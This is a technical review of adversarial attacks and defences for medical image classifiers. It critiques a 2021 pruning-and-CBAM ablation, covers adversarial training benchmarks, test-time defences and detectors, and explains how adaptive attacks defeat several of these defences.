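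*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) counts a transfer as successful if the target model changes its answer, whether or not its original answer was correct. A collapsed network may give almost every image the same label, which a small perturbation would rarely change. This would fit the very low JSMA figure, but PGD would then have to be strong enough to change most labels.

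A stricter definition requires both networks to predict the same wrong label. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) calls this "the same mistake effect" and measures it among images that both networks misclassify. If a collapsed network always predicted "pneumonia", its rate under this definition would depend only on how often the attack had made the surrogate predict "pneumonia". The rate could then be very low for one attack and very high for another, as it is here.

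The accuracies and success rates may also have come from different copies of the networks. Whatever the cause, low attack success rates against a network that gets three quarters of its diagnoses wrong are not evidence of robustness. If success meant changing the label, attacks on a program that answered "no finding" to every X-ray would have a success rate of zero.

### The ablation results

The pruned network in the ablation comes from the first step of the sweep and retains 80% of the original weights. The table gives the chest X-ray results in per cent, and lower attack success is better.

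| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | DeepFool | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-34 | 88.71 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pruned | 81.74 | 81.22 | 43.48 | 89.03 | 54.11 | 65.12 |
| BAM | 87.08 | 70.26 | 65.89 | 46.75 | 67.26 | 70.56 |
| Self-attention | 89.65 | 44.21 | 42.87 | 37.64 | 47.23 | 56.23 |
| CBAM | 91.93 | 27.14 | 37.80 | 25.46 | 31.25 | 40.36 |
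| CBAM and pruned | 86.19 | 27.88 | 35.61 | 22.82 | 30.51 | 40.72 |

The other two datasets gave a similar ranking.

| Images and network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | DeepFool | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, pruned | 97.49 | 82.35 | 76.30 | 67.86 | 84.32 | 85.06 |
| Retina, BAM | 96.39 | 80.78 | 88.43 | 81.55 | 70.19 | 74.73 |
| Retina, self-attention | 99.52 | 65.66 | 59.40 | 46.30 | 69.96 | 71.82 |
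| Retina, CBAM | 98.03 | 46.35 | 49.44 | 37.24 | 55.95 | 66.08 |
| Retina, CBAM and pruned | 97.64 | 45.39 | 48.34 | 36.04 | 54.83 | 66.25 |
| Skin, pruned | 82.38 | 79.03 | 52.90 | 97.22 | 65.22 | 50.04 |
| Skin, BAM | 84.62 | 86.87 | 73.45 | 69.01 | 68.63 | 72.92 |
| Skin, self-attention | 91.96 | 77.76 | 62.49 | 72.11 | 62.25 | 69.80 |
| Skin, CBAM | 84.57 | 62.32 | 51.67 | 48.55 | 53.42 | 50.36 |
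| Skin, CBAM and pruned | 84.43 | 62.27 | 51.88 | 47.58 | 53.02 | 49.05 |

CBAM accounts for nearly all of the combined network's resistance. It beat pruning in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and adding pruning to it lowered attack success by only 0.75 percentage points on average. The largest reduction was 2.64 points, under PGD on X-rays, and in four cases the combined network did slightly worse than CBAM alone.

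On X-rays, pruning also cut the CBAM network's clean accuracy from 91.93% to 86.19%, which means about 57 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 unaltered images. But the combined network resisted at most 23 more images per 1,000 when PGD altered every image it could.

CBAM's advantage over BAM has at least two possible explanations. CBAM can weaken features, while BAM can only strengthen them, so CBAM might suppress more of the irrelevant texture. Developers also usually put CBAM in every block but BAM at only a few points between a network's stages, so CBAM may have made the network more different from the surrogate. That would reduce the transfer of attacks without making the network any harder to attack directly, as Agrawal and colleagues found on CIFAR-10.

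Chen and colleagues report p-values for the combined network's advantage but do not name the test or the number of training runs. Some of the values are hard to believe. For FGSM on skin images they give p = 0.0345, although the combined network beat CBAM by only 0.05 percentage points, a difference of about five images even if they had attacked all 10,015. For JSMA on retinal images they give p = 0.0061 and write that the combined network did better than the others, but in their results CBAM alone did slightly better.

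### Whether the two effects are independent

If pruning and CBAM protected images independently, the attack's success rates against each should multiply. PGD images fooled the pruned X-ray network 89.03% of the time and the CBAM network 25.46% of the time, so they should fool a network with both 0.8903 × 0.2546 = 22.7% of the time. The measured rate was 22.82%, so the two defences appear to act independently.

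For DeepFool on the same X-rays, however, the product is 0.5411 × 0.3125 = 16.9%, but the measured rate was 30.51%, almost the same as with CBAM alone. This is an interaction, meaning the effect of one change depends on whether the other is present. The table shows the product followed by the measured rate for every attack.

| Attack | Chest X-ray | Retina | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 22.0 / 27.9 | 38.2 / 45.4 | 49.3 / 62.3 |
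| Carlini-Wagner | 16.4 / 35.6 | 37.7 / 48.3 | 27.3 / 51.9 |
| PGD | 22.7 / 22.8 | 25.3 / 36.0 | 47.2 / 47.6 |
| DeepFool | 16.9 / 30.5 | 47.2 / 54.8 | 34.8 / 53.0 |
| JSMA | 26.3 / 40.7 | 56.2 / 66.3 | 25.2 / 49.1 |

Only two of the 15 results match the product, both under PGD. In both, pruning alone had hardly any effect, so the product is close to CBAM's own rate. On skin images, the expected rate is 47.2% if the two defences act independently and 48.6% if pruning adds no benefit. The measured rate was 47.6%, and one training run is not enough to distinguish between these two possibilities.

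The other 13 results suggest that pruning and CBAM mostly stopped the same adversarial images. Suppose half of the images cross the surrogate's boundary so narrowly that any other network classifies them correctly, and the other half fool every network. Pruning alone, CBAM alone and the two together would then each give an attack success rate of 50%, while the product of the two separate rates would be 25%. The skin results are close to this pattern. Under Carlini-Wagner, the rates were 52.9% with pruning, 51.7% with CBAM and 51.9% with both, and under JSMA all three were within about a point of 50%.

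Katzir and Elovici found direct evidence that some images are much easier to transfer than others. They trained 101 digit classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and used one as the surrogate. For each of 1,000 images, they made 100 adversarial versions very close to the surrogate's boundary, then recorded the share of the other 100 networks that each version fooled. The standard deviation of this share was 0.18 across all versions of all images but averaged only 0.02 among versions of the same image, so whether an attack transferred depended mainly on the original image.

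The missing control also affects the test for independence. Let b be the share of the adversarial images that would fool a second plain ResNet-34. Pruning's own effect is then its success rate p divided by b, and CBAM's is its rate q divided by b. If the two effects are independent, the combined rate should be

b × (p/b) × (q/b) = pq/b

The simple product assumes that b is 100%. For DeepFool on X-rays, the formula matches the measured 30.51% if b is about 55%. Since 54.11% of the images fooled the pruned network, pruning itself would then have had almost no effect. CBAM would still have cut the rate from 55% to 31%, but this is much smaller than the reported fall from 100%. The formula applies to pruning only if the pruned network was trained separately. If Chen and colleagues pruned the surrogate itself, the two networks would share most of their weights, and a second ResNet-34 might resist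 more images than the pruned one did.

### The authors' own reading

Chen and colleagues call attention "a very critical module" and acknowledge that adding pruning to CBAM improves robustness relatively little. To show that pruning still contributes, they charted, for each dataset and attack, how many adversarial images only the pruned network resisted, how many only the CBAM network resisted, and how many both resisted. CBAM resisted more images than pruning, and the overlap was large. But pruning also stopped some images that CBAM did not, so they conclude that it has a role of its own.

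The counts compare two separate networks, so they do not show what happens when one network has both changes. On X-rays, the combined network resisted 69.49% of DeepFool images and CBAM alone resisted 68.75%. If pruning alone resisted many images that CBAM alone did not, the combined network either failed on most of those images or failed on a similar number that CBAM alone had resisted. Two plain ResNet-34s trained from different seeds would probably also each resist some images that the other did not, so this pattern alone is not good evidence that pruning and CBAM play different defensive roles.

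Chen and colleagues use Grad-CAM maps to explain CBAM's success. Pruning left the maps unchanged, while CBAM gave a smaller and more accurate area of focus than BAM or self-attention. They argue that a smaller area forces an attacker to make larger changes within it. They show example images but do not measure the size of the area or relate it to which adversarial images the network resisted. Wasserman's X-ray networks are a counterexample, since soft attention concentrated their maps but did not make the networks more robust.

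The paper's second argument for attention is inconsistent. Chen and colleagues compare CBAM to a training method that makes networks rely on local features, but they also write that local features generalise poorly to adversarial examples. They later state that robustness requires more attention to the global characteristics of the data.

### What a sound ablation would need

Some papers on attention modules leave out the ablation. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* reports 96.73% test accuracy for an InceptionResNetV2 with CBAM but leaves the comparison with and without CBAM to future work. It also compares its accuracy with figures that other papers obtained on different data. These results don't show whether CBAM helped.

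Chen and colleagues trained networks with neither change, with pruning alone, with CBAM alone and with both. All four are needed to tell whether each change has the same effect alone as it does alongside the other. But the rate for the plain network must be measured on a plain network other than the one that supplied the adversarial images. Training a few more networks would distinguish between the explanations that the 2021 study leaves open.

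| Extra network | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-34 from a new seed | How much resistance comes from being a different network? |
| Plain ResNet-34 with the same extra training as the pruned one | Does retraining explain the effect of pruning? |
| ResNet-34 with a random 20% of weights removed | Does it matter which weights go? |
| Smaller network with 17 million weights, trained from the start | Does size alone explain the effect? |
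| ResNet-34 with CBAM's factors fixed at their average values | Does it matter that the factors adapt to each image? |

The smaller network should have the same general design as the large one. Rodriguez and colleagues compared networks that differed in size, depth and layout all at once, which made the results hard to interpret.

Each version also needs several training runs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) trained networks from ten seeds and measured certified robustness, the share of cases in which a mathematical proof rules out any adversarial example within the budget. Its standard deviation across seeds was 28.8%, and the best and worst seeds were 83% apart. The paper contrasts this with earlier work on ImageNet, where accuracy varied by 0.1% across 50 seeds. Certified robustness is a different measure from transfer success, so these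 figures do not give the margin of error for the 2021 study, but they do show that stable accuracy across seeds does not guarantee stable robustness. With five seeds, four combinations and three datasets, the basic experiment would need 60 networks. The tester could then compare pruning's average effect of 0.75 points with the variation between seeds.

Clean accuracy needs to match too, because a network that makes more ordinary mistakes will misclassify more of the altered images even if the alterations do nothing. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) avoids this problem by attacking only images that every network under comparison classifies correctly beforehand. That makes the attack rates comparable but hides any drop in accuracy caused by a change to the network, so the tester should also report accuracy on all clean images. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability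 of Medical Image Analysis Systems* adds another check by shuffling each perturbation's values across the image. The shuffled noise was just as strong but had almost no effect on X-ray networks, so the attack's pattern caused the damage.

Any transfer tests in the study need more than one surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* used eight surrogates and sixteen targets, each with both ordinary and adversarial training, to separate the effects of architecture, training and size. For this ablation, the tester could compute adversarial images on each of the four combinations and try them on all the others. If CBAM makes a network more robust, a network with CBAM should resist images from a range of surrogates better than a plain network does. If the benefit comes only from a mismatch with the plain ResNet-34, it should disappear when the images come from another network with CBAM.

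The most important addition to the ablation study is a white-box attack on every version of the model, computed on that version's own weights. AutoAttack at several small perturbation limits would be a good start, with DeepFool at its normal overshoot to estimate the distance to the decision boundary. Pruning needs no special attack, since a deleted weight is just zero, but CBAM gives an attacker another target. An adaptive attack could try to lower the spatial factors over the lesion or raise them elsewhere, and keep whichever variant works best.

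The tester needs to attack the combined network even after breaking each part. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, which testing the parts separately would not have revealed. The designers had trained the networks against attacks that often failed to find adversarial examples, so the networks did not withstand stronger attacks.

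## Defences designed for natural images, applied to medical images

Chen and colleagues concluded that pruning and CBAM suit medical images better than existing defences designed for everyday photographs, or natural images. Three different findings could lie behind such a conclusion, and each needs its own evidence:

- A defence fails on medical images. Testers can show this with a strong white-box attack on a defended medical network.
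- A defence works on medical images but protects them less well than photographs. Showing this requires the same defence and the same attack on both kinds of image.
- A defence never worked on photographs. Its failure on X-rays then has nothing to do with X-rays.

### The rival defences in the 2021 study

Chen and colleagues compared their network with an autoencoder, an activation function called k-winners-take-all, and InvGAN, which rebuilds images with a generative network. They tested all of them on images that had fooled an ordinary ResNet-34. The table gives clean accuracy followed by the success rate of transferred PGD images, in per cent.

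| Network | Chest X-ray | Retina | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-34 | 88.71 / 100 | 97.71 / 100 | 86.12 / 100 |
| Autoencoder | 87.69 / 47.47 | 96.15 / 61.46 | 86.05 / 83.28 |
| k-winners-take-all | 85.37 / 30.71 | 93.27 / 52.33 | 84.44 / 52.43 |
| InvGAN | 81.45 / 23.30 | 89.54 / 37.04 | 79.54 / 50.36 |
| CBAM and pruned | 86.19 / 22.82 | 97.64 / 36.04 | 84.43 / 47.58 |

The combined network had the lowest PGD rate on every dataset, but InvGAN's rate was always within three percentage points of it. On X-rays, InvGAN had lower rates than the combined network for FGSM (27.47% compared with 27.88%) and JSMA (38.53% compared with 40.72%). The autoencoder had the lowest JSMA rate on retinal images, at 62.73%, although Chen and colleagues mark CBAM's 66.08% as the best result.

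InvGAN was also 4.7 to 8.1 points less accurate than the combined network on clean images, while its attack success rates were at most 4.6 points higher. If any wrong diagnosis counted as a successful attack, InvGAN's extra errors on clean images could account for the combined network's entire advantage under attack.

These results do not show that the three rival defences failed on medical images. They also cannot show that the rivals work less well there than on photographs, because Chen and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits only for pruning. The comparison also leaves out adversarial training, although Chen and colleagues write that researchers agree it improves robustness.

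### k-winners-take-all

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) replaced the usual ReLU activation function with one that keeps the k largest values in a whole layer and sets the rest to zero. They fixed the share of values to keep, γ, so k grows with the size of the layer. With γ = 0.1, a layer of 64 feature maps, each 56 by 56, keeps 20,070 of its 200,704 values.

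This makes the network's output jump. Suppose a layer has two values, 1.00 and 0.99, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −2 and adds the results. With ReLU, the output is 0.02, and a slight change to the image that swaps the two values moves it smoothly to −0.02. With k = 1, only the larger value is kept, so the same swap makes the output jump from 2 to −2. The gradient doesn't reflect this jump, because the smaller value is switched off and its gradient is zero.

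Xiao and colleagues proved that in a layer with random weights, the wider the layer, the smaller the input change needed to alter the set of winners. A tiny change to almost any image should therefore cross a discontinuity. Attackers had approximated the hidden gradients of earlier defences, but Xiao and colleagues knew of no smooth approximation to k-winners-take-all and expected the errors of any such approximation to build up from layer to layer. They aimed to make adversarial examples hard to find rather than to eliminate them.

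Tramèr and colleagues found those examples in 2020. They attacked two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. At that budget, Xiao and colleagues had reported robust accuracies of 13.1% after ordinary training and 50.0% after adversarial training. PGD still succeeded only by chance with 400 steps instead of 40, because the loss stayed flat between sudden jumps. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps and revealed the overall slope. After 100 steps of this attack, robust accuracy was 0% with ordinary training and 0.16% with adversarial training, so the new activation function had cancelled the benefit of adversarial training.

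K-winners-take-all never worked on photographs, so biological texture isn't needed to explain its weakness on medical images. Chen and colleagues tested it a year after the attack on it appeared, and only with transferred images. Its 30.71% PGD rate on X-rays therefore does not rule out a white-box attack that succeeds every time. Tramèr and colleagues warn that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, so they can rarely disprove a modest claim of robustness.

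### Autoencoders and generative networks

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. If it was trained on clean images, the rebuilt copy may leave out the attacker's pattern. The work Chen and colleagues cite for this defence concerns classifiers of radio signals, so it was not designed for photographs.

A white-box attacker can treat the autoencoder and the classifier as one network and compute gradients through both. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the whole defence this way, including any preprocessing, but Chen and colleagues did not run such an attack. Their autoencoder failed on 47% to 83% of PGD images made without knowledge of it, and an attack designed against it would probably succeed more often.

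A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the other network learns to tell generated images from real ones. Defense-GAN, published in 2018, searches for the generated image closest to the input image and classifies it in place of the input. InvGAN replaces this search with an encoder that estimates the generator's numbers directly.

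Athalye and colleagues only partially broke Defense-GAN, a masked-gradient defence, in 2018 tests on handwritten digits. According to Chen and colleagues, InvGAN can also help a white-box attacker to recast the attack as a search over the generator's input numbers. The attacker then looks for a generated image that the classifier gets wrong. A defence that replaces inputs with generated images is unlikely to change that image much.

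Defences that clean or rebuild the image may be especially weak on medical images. Dong and colleagues point out that the regions that determine a diagnosis often cover only a few pixels, so cleaning may remove them. A generator trained on few examples of small haemorrhages might rebuild a diseased retina as a healthy one. InvGAN's accuracy on clean images was 6.6 to 8.2 points lower than the plain ResNet-34's, which fits this concern. But a badly trained generator would also lower accuracy on photographs, and Chen and colleagues found the GAN defence difficult to train.

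### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training changes what the network learns instead of trying to hide or clean the attack. Its standard form, from Mądry and colleagues, nests one optimisation inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, and E is the average over the training images. For each image, PGD looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Since the attack depends on the current weights, it has to run again at every step.

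TRADES adds its penalty for inconsistent predictions to the loss on the original image:

min over θ of E[ L(f_θ(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL(f_θ(x) ‖ f_θ(x + δ)) ]

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose a network gives a diseased image a 0.9 probability of disease, and an attack lowers this to 0.4. Standard adversarial training uses only the altered copy, so the loss is −log 0.4, or 0.92. TRADES adds the loss on the original, 0.11, to β times the divergence between the two predictions, 0.55. With β = 6, a common setting, the total is 3.4. A larger β gives stable predictions more weight relative to correct ones.

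### A benchmark on retinal and skin images

Dong and colleagues compared five kinds of adversarial training on medical classifiers: standard PGD training; TRADES; MART, which gives special treatment to images the network misclassifies; HAT, which aims to limit the loss of clean accuracy; and MPAdvT, which was designed for medical networks. They trained on 960 of the 1,200 retinal photographs in the Messidor collection, which has four grades of disease, and on skin images in three classes from a collection of 2,750. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images and under white-box AutoAttack at 8/255.

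| Training | Retina, ResNet-18 | Retina, WRN-28-10 | Skin, ResNet-18 | Skin, WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0 / 0.0 | 63.7 / 0.0 | 60.0 / 0.1 | 69.6 / 0.0 |
| PGD | 46.7 / 28.3 | 57.9 / 41.5 | 52.0 / 20.9 | 62.4 / 31.8 |
| TRADES | 44.6 / 12.5 | 58.5 / 42.8 | 52.9 / 12.7 | 63.1 / 32.3 |
| MART | 42.5 / 36.7 | 56.6 / 40.3 | 49.6 / 14.0 | 61.8 / 33.8 |
| MPAdvT | 47.3 / 29.8 | 59.2 / 43.7 | 52.8 / 22.5 | 63.7 / 34.0 |
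| HAT | 46.7 / 1.7 | 61.2 / 43.9 | 57.1 / 12.5 | 65.2 / 34.7 |

Adversarial training improves robustness on these medical images. AutoAttack fooled the ordinary networks on nearly every image, while most of the adversarially trained ones kept between a quarter and three quarters of their clean accuracy.

The ranking of the methods is much less certain. HAT gave ResNet-18 a robust accuracy of 1.7% on retinal images, the worst of the five methods, but it gave the best result on the wide ResNet. If the remaining 240 retinal images formed the test set, one percentage point would be two or three images.

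WRN-28-10, the largest network, was the most robust on both datasets with every method. MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, reached only 24.2% on retinal images and 23.2% on skin images with PGD training. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that medical networks are fragile because they have too many weights, but the three architectures also differ in layout, and WRN-28-10 was more accurate on clean images too.

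Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks allow a rough comparison with photographs. One of the unpruned ResNet-18s in the 2024 pruning benchmark kept 61% of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Dong and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained with PGD, also kept 61% of its clean accuracy on retinal images, but only 40% on skin images. The comparison is poorly controlled, since CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images and ten classes. These results do not suggest that adversarial training generally fails on medical images, though the skin result means it may be less effective on them.

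Adversarial training would probably also have done well in a transfer test like the one in 2021. PGD images computed on a MobileNetV2 at 8/255 lowered the accuracy of PGD-trained ResNet-18s only from 46.7% to 44.6% on retinal images and from 52.0% to 47.5% on skin images. AutoAttack lowered the same networks' accuracy to 28.3% and 20.9%, so the transfer test greatly overstated their robustness.

### The cost in clean accuracy

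Every adversarially trained network in the table lost between 2.5 and 10.4 percentage points of clean accuracy. PGD training lowered the skin ResNet-18's accuracy by eight points, which means 80 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 unaltered images. A hospital would face these extra errors every day, even if nobody ever attacked the system. Dong and colleagues describe this as an ethical dilemma and ask whether protection from a potential attack matters more than an accurate diagnosis.

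Adversarial training does not always reduce performance on clean images. Dong and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on 8,000 chest X-rays with labels for 14 diseases. On clean images, the AUC was 0.710 after ordinary training, 0.714 after PGD training at 8/255, and 0.736 after PGD training at 4/255. They suggest that small perturbations act as extra training data when all the images share a similar anatomy. The protection was limited, however. The network trained at 8/255 had an AUC of 0.531 under PGD attacks at 4/255, hardly better than guessing, and 0.355 under attacks at 8/255.

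PGD training also takes longer. On the same processor, an epoch took 54 seconds on retinal images and 65 on skin images, compared with 16 and 17 for ordinary training. For networks that outline organs or lesions, the increase was more than tenfold. The extra time matters less for a dataset of a thousand images than for one of a hundred thousand.

### Small and unbalanced datasets

A network with little to learn from can look robust because it barely responds to the image. When Dong and colleagues reduced the retinal task to two classes, the MART-trained ResNet-18 was 55.0% accurate on clean images and 49.2% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255, by far the smallest drop of any method. However, random guessing would be right half the time. Robust accuracy is hard to interpret here without the accuracy for each class, which would also show whether adversarial training had reduced accuracy on a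 rare disease to preserve it on a common one.

Another of Dong and colleagues' results is also weaker when many of the diseases are rare. They used a version of CLIP, a network that learns to match images with text, which other researchers had adapted to radiology. They adversarially trained it on one collection of chest X-rays and tested it on three others without further training. On CheXpert, clean AUC was about 0.86 and AUC under PGD was about 0.69. On PadChest, which covers 192 findings, many of them rare, clean AUC was 0.60 to 0.63 and AUC under PGD was 0.48 to 0.51, no better than chance. Dong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the robustness generalises effectively.

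Unlabelled images may help where labels are scarce. Dong and colleagues describe a method in which the network itself labels these images, which are then used in adversarial training. They also cite evidence that, on small medical datasets, networks first trained on unlabelled images were more accurate and more robust than networks that started with weights trained on another task.

### Adversarial training with data augmentation

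Changes in contrast between scanners can also mislead a network, and adversarial training does not necessarily help with them. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, tried to protect against both problems at once. Their method, RTDA, trains on adversarial examples and adds a penalty when the network's predictions differ between the original image, an adversarial copy and a copy with other changes, such as higher contrast. They trained five networks per method on each of three datasets:

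- 6,432 chest X-rays, labelled as COVID-19, pneumonia or normal
- 9,173 mammograms, with and without cancer
- 3,119 ultrasound frames from 195 videos, in the same three classes as the X-rays

On X-rays, neither standard adversarial training nor RTDA lowered clean accuracy. Standard adversarial training was more robust than RTDA at large perturbation budgets, by three to five percentage points, but less robust to a change in contrast. On ultrasound, both methods lowered clean accuracy, and standard adversarial training was again more robust. RTDA resisted PGD best only on mammograms.

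Martínez-Martínez and colleagues thought the mammogram networks were hard to attack because the images are large (1,024 by 1,024 pixels). Even the ordinary network stayed above 50% accuracy up to an attack budget of 5. They do not state the norm, but a budget of 5 could not be an L∞ distance on a 0-to-1 scale. If it is an L2 distance on that scale, spreading it evenly over a greyscale mammogram changes each pixel by only about one grey level. The networks may therefore have looked robust because the attack was faint. The study tested only one attack, PGD.

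### A CT study that cut attack success to 7%

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that assesses image quality by detecting faint cylinders in CT scans of an acrylic block. The network predicts where a cylinder is and how confidently a human observer would see it, on a scale from 0 to 3. Hospitals could use such a network to find the lowest radiation dose that still gives a usable scan. The dataset had 30,000 images of the block and none of patients.

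The Carlini-Wagner attack changed the confidence score in 52% of cases before adversarial training and in 7% afterwards. When Balli and colleagues also trained the network to resist attacks on location, the rate was 13%. The networks detected and located the cylinders about as well as before, with no statistically significant difference. The attacks had to be generated afresh during training, because retraining on a fixed set of adversarial examples had not helped.

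However, 7% is almost certainly too low a measure of the remaining weakness. With no distance limit, the Carlini-Wagner attack should succeed on nearly every image, yet it failed on almost half even before the defence. FGSM, a much simpler attack, reached a 75% success rate on the undefended network. After adversarial training, FGSM still peaked at about 60% with a budget of 0.1, and a working Carlini-Wagner attack should do at least as well.

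One possible cause is a poor gradient through the conversion step, in which Balli and colleagues turned the network's single output number into four artificial class scores for the attack to use. The FGSM results are better evidence of a benefit, because adversarial training reduced the success rate to nearly zero for budgets up to 0.01. Testing with PGD or AutoAttack at the same budgets would show whether that protection is real or a result of gradient masking.

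### Random filters in a multimodal network

*Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* compares Robust-MAIL, its adversarially trained network with random filters, with six earlier defences, many of them designed for natural images. Robust-MAIL had the highest accuracy under PGD attack on all six datasets in the comparison. It reached 65.6% on HAM10000, against 60.8% for the best earlier defence, and 90.5% on tuberculosis X-rays, against 86.2%. On the other four datasets, it led by about two points.

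The AutoAttack results cast doubt on all these figures. Accuracy was higher under AutoAttack than under PGD for every defence on every dataset, including Robust-MAIL on HAM10000 (78.6% under AutoAttack). AutoAttack is the stronger attack, so it should normally give lower accuracy. The paper lists AutoAttack as a black-box attack, which suggests an unusual setup.

Robust-MAIL's random filters would also disrupt an ordinary attack, because it draws one set while the attacker computes the image and another when it classifies that image. An attack that does not average over many draws must therefore partly transfer from one random network to another. Like the 2021 study, the comparison has no results on photographs, so it cannot show that the six earlier defences suit medical images less well than photographs.

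### Test-time defences for vision-language models

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation for large pretrained networks, so defences that need no retraining are attractive. *Secure yet fragile* (Fime, Samiha and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on CLIP. Test-Time Counter-Attack adds its own perturbation to each incoming image to push CLIP's internal representation of the image away from where the attack left it. CLIPure adjusts the representation directly, moving it toward one more typical of clean images.

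Fime and colleagues simulated five hospitals training a shared classifier on top of CLIP without exchanging images. They used MedMNIST collections of colon tissue, organs in CT slices and kidney cells. A white-box attacker had the full network from one hospital, and iterative attacks severely reduced accuracy. Both defences helped, but they found CLIPure's improvements more consistent across datasets and attack strengths.

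Their iterative attacks were weaker than the stated budgets suggest. At the medium setting, the budget was 0.03 but the step size was 0.001. MI-FGSM, which is iterative FGSM with momentum, took ten steps from the original image, so it could change a pixel by at most 0.01. At the strong setting, it could change a pixel by at most 0.03, though the budget was 0.05.

Fime and colleagues also say that they used identical attacks on the defended and undefended systems. If they computed the adversarial images without accounting for the defence, the results show only that the defences can undo an attack not designed to overcome them. An adaptive attacker would include the counter-attack or the purification step in the gradient calculation. Until someone tests such an attack on medical images, the reported improvement is best treated as an upper limit on the defences' benefit.

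### Detecting adversarial examples

A detector flags suspicious images for someone else to diagnose. Ma and colleagues found that medical networks were easy to fool but that the attacks were also easy to detect. Simple detectors separated clean from adversarial medical images with an AUC above 98%.

Their detectors examined the network's internal features. One estimated how densely the features of clean images surround those of the new image, because a standard attack tends to push the features into an empty region. Another used local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how quickly the number of neighbouring images grows with distance. Medical images of the same body part look much alike, so their features probably form tight clusters that make an outlier easy to spot.

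Attacks can also change an image's pixels in measurable ways. Balli and colleagues compared 93 measures of brightness and texture in original and attacked CT images. Most hardly changed, but a texture measure called ClusterShade rose by about 35% in successful FGSM attacks on the confidence score and by about 20% in successful Carlini-Wagner attacks.

Even an excellent detector could be impractical if attacks are rare. If one image in 10,000 is adversarial and the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean images, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every attack.

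The larger problem is that standard attacks are not designed to evade detection. Tramèr and colleagues studied a detector for photographs that adds random noise to an image and measures how much the class scores change. The detector could recognise PGD images because they made the network abnormally confident, and Carlini-Wagner images because they were so close to the decision boundary that noise easily changed their predicted labels. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

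Tramèr and colleagues evaded it by changing the goal of the attack. They picked a clean image from another class and used PGD to make the altered image produce the same class scores:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂²

Here z gives the class scores, x′ is the altered image and x_t is the clean image from the other class. The classifier's confidence on the altered images was ordinary, and the detector caught only 17% of them, or 10% in a version with ten kinds of noise. When the attackers also averaged over the random noise, the detector caught none, and every image still fooled the classifier. Later attacks on medical networks used a similar idea against detectors that examine features. They added a loss term that keeps the altered image's features close to those of clean images.

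Such imitation is harder against an adversarially trained network, because small perturbations change its class scores less. Tramèr and colleagues leave open how well their detector would work with such a network. Dong and colleagues describe a defence for retinal OCT scans that combines adversarial training with a detector. They list FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner as the attacks used to test it. In their standard forms, none of these attacks is designed to evade a detector.
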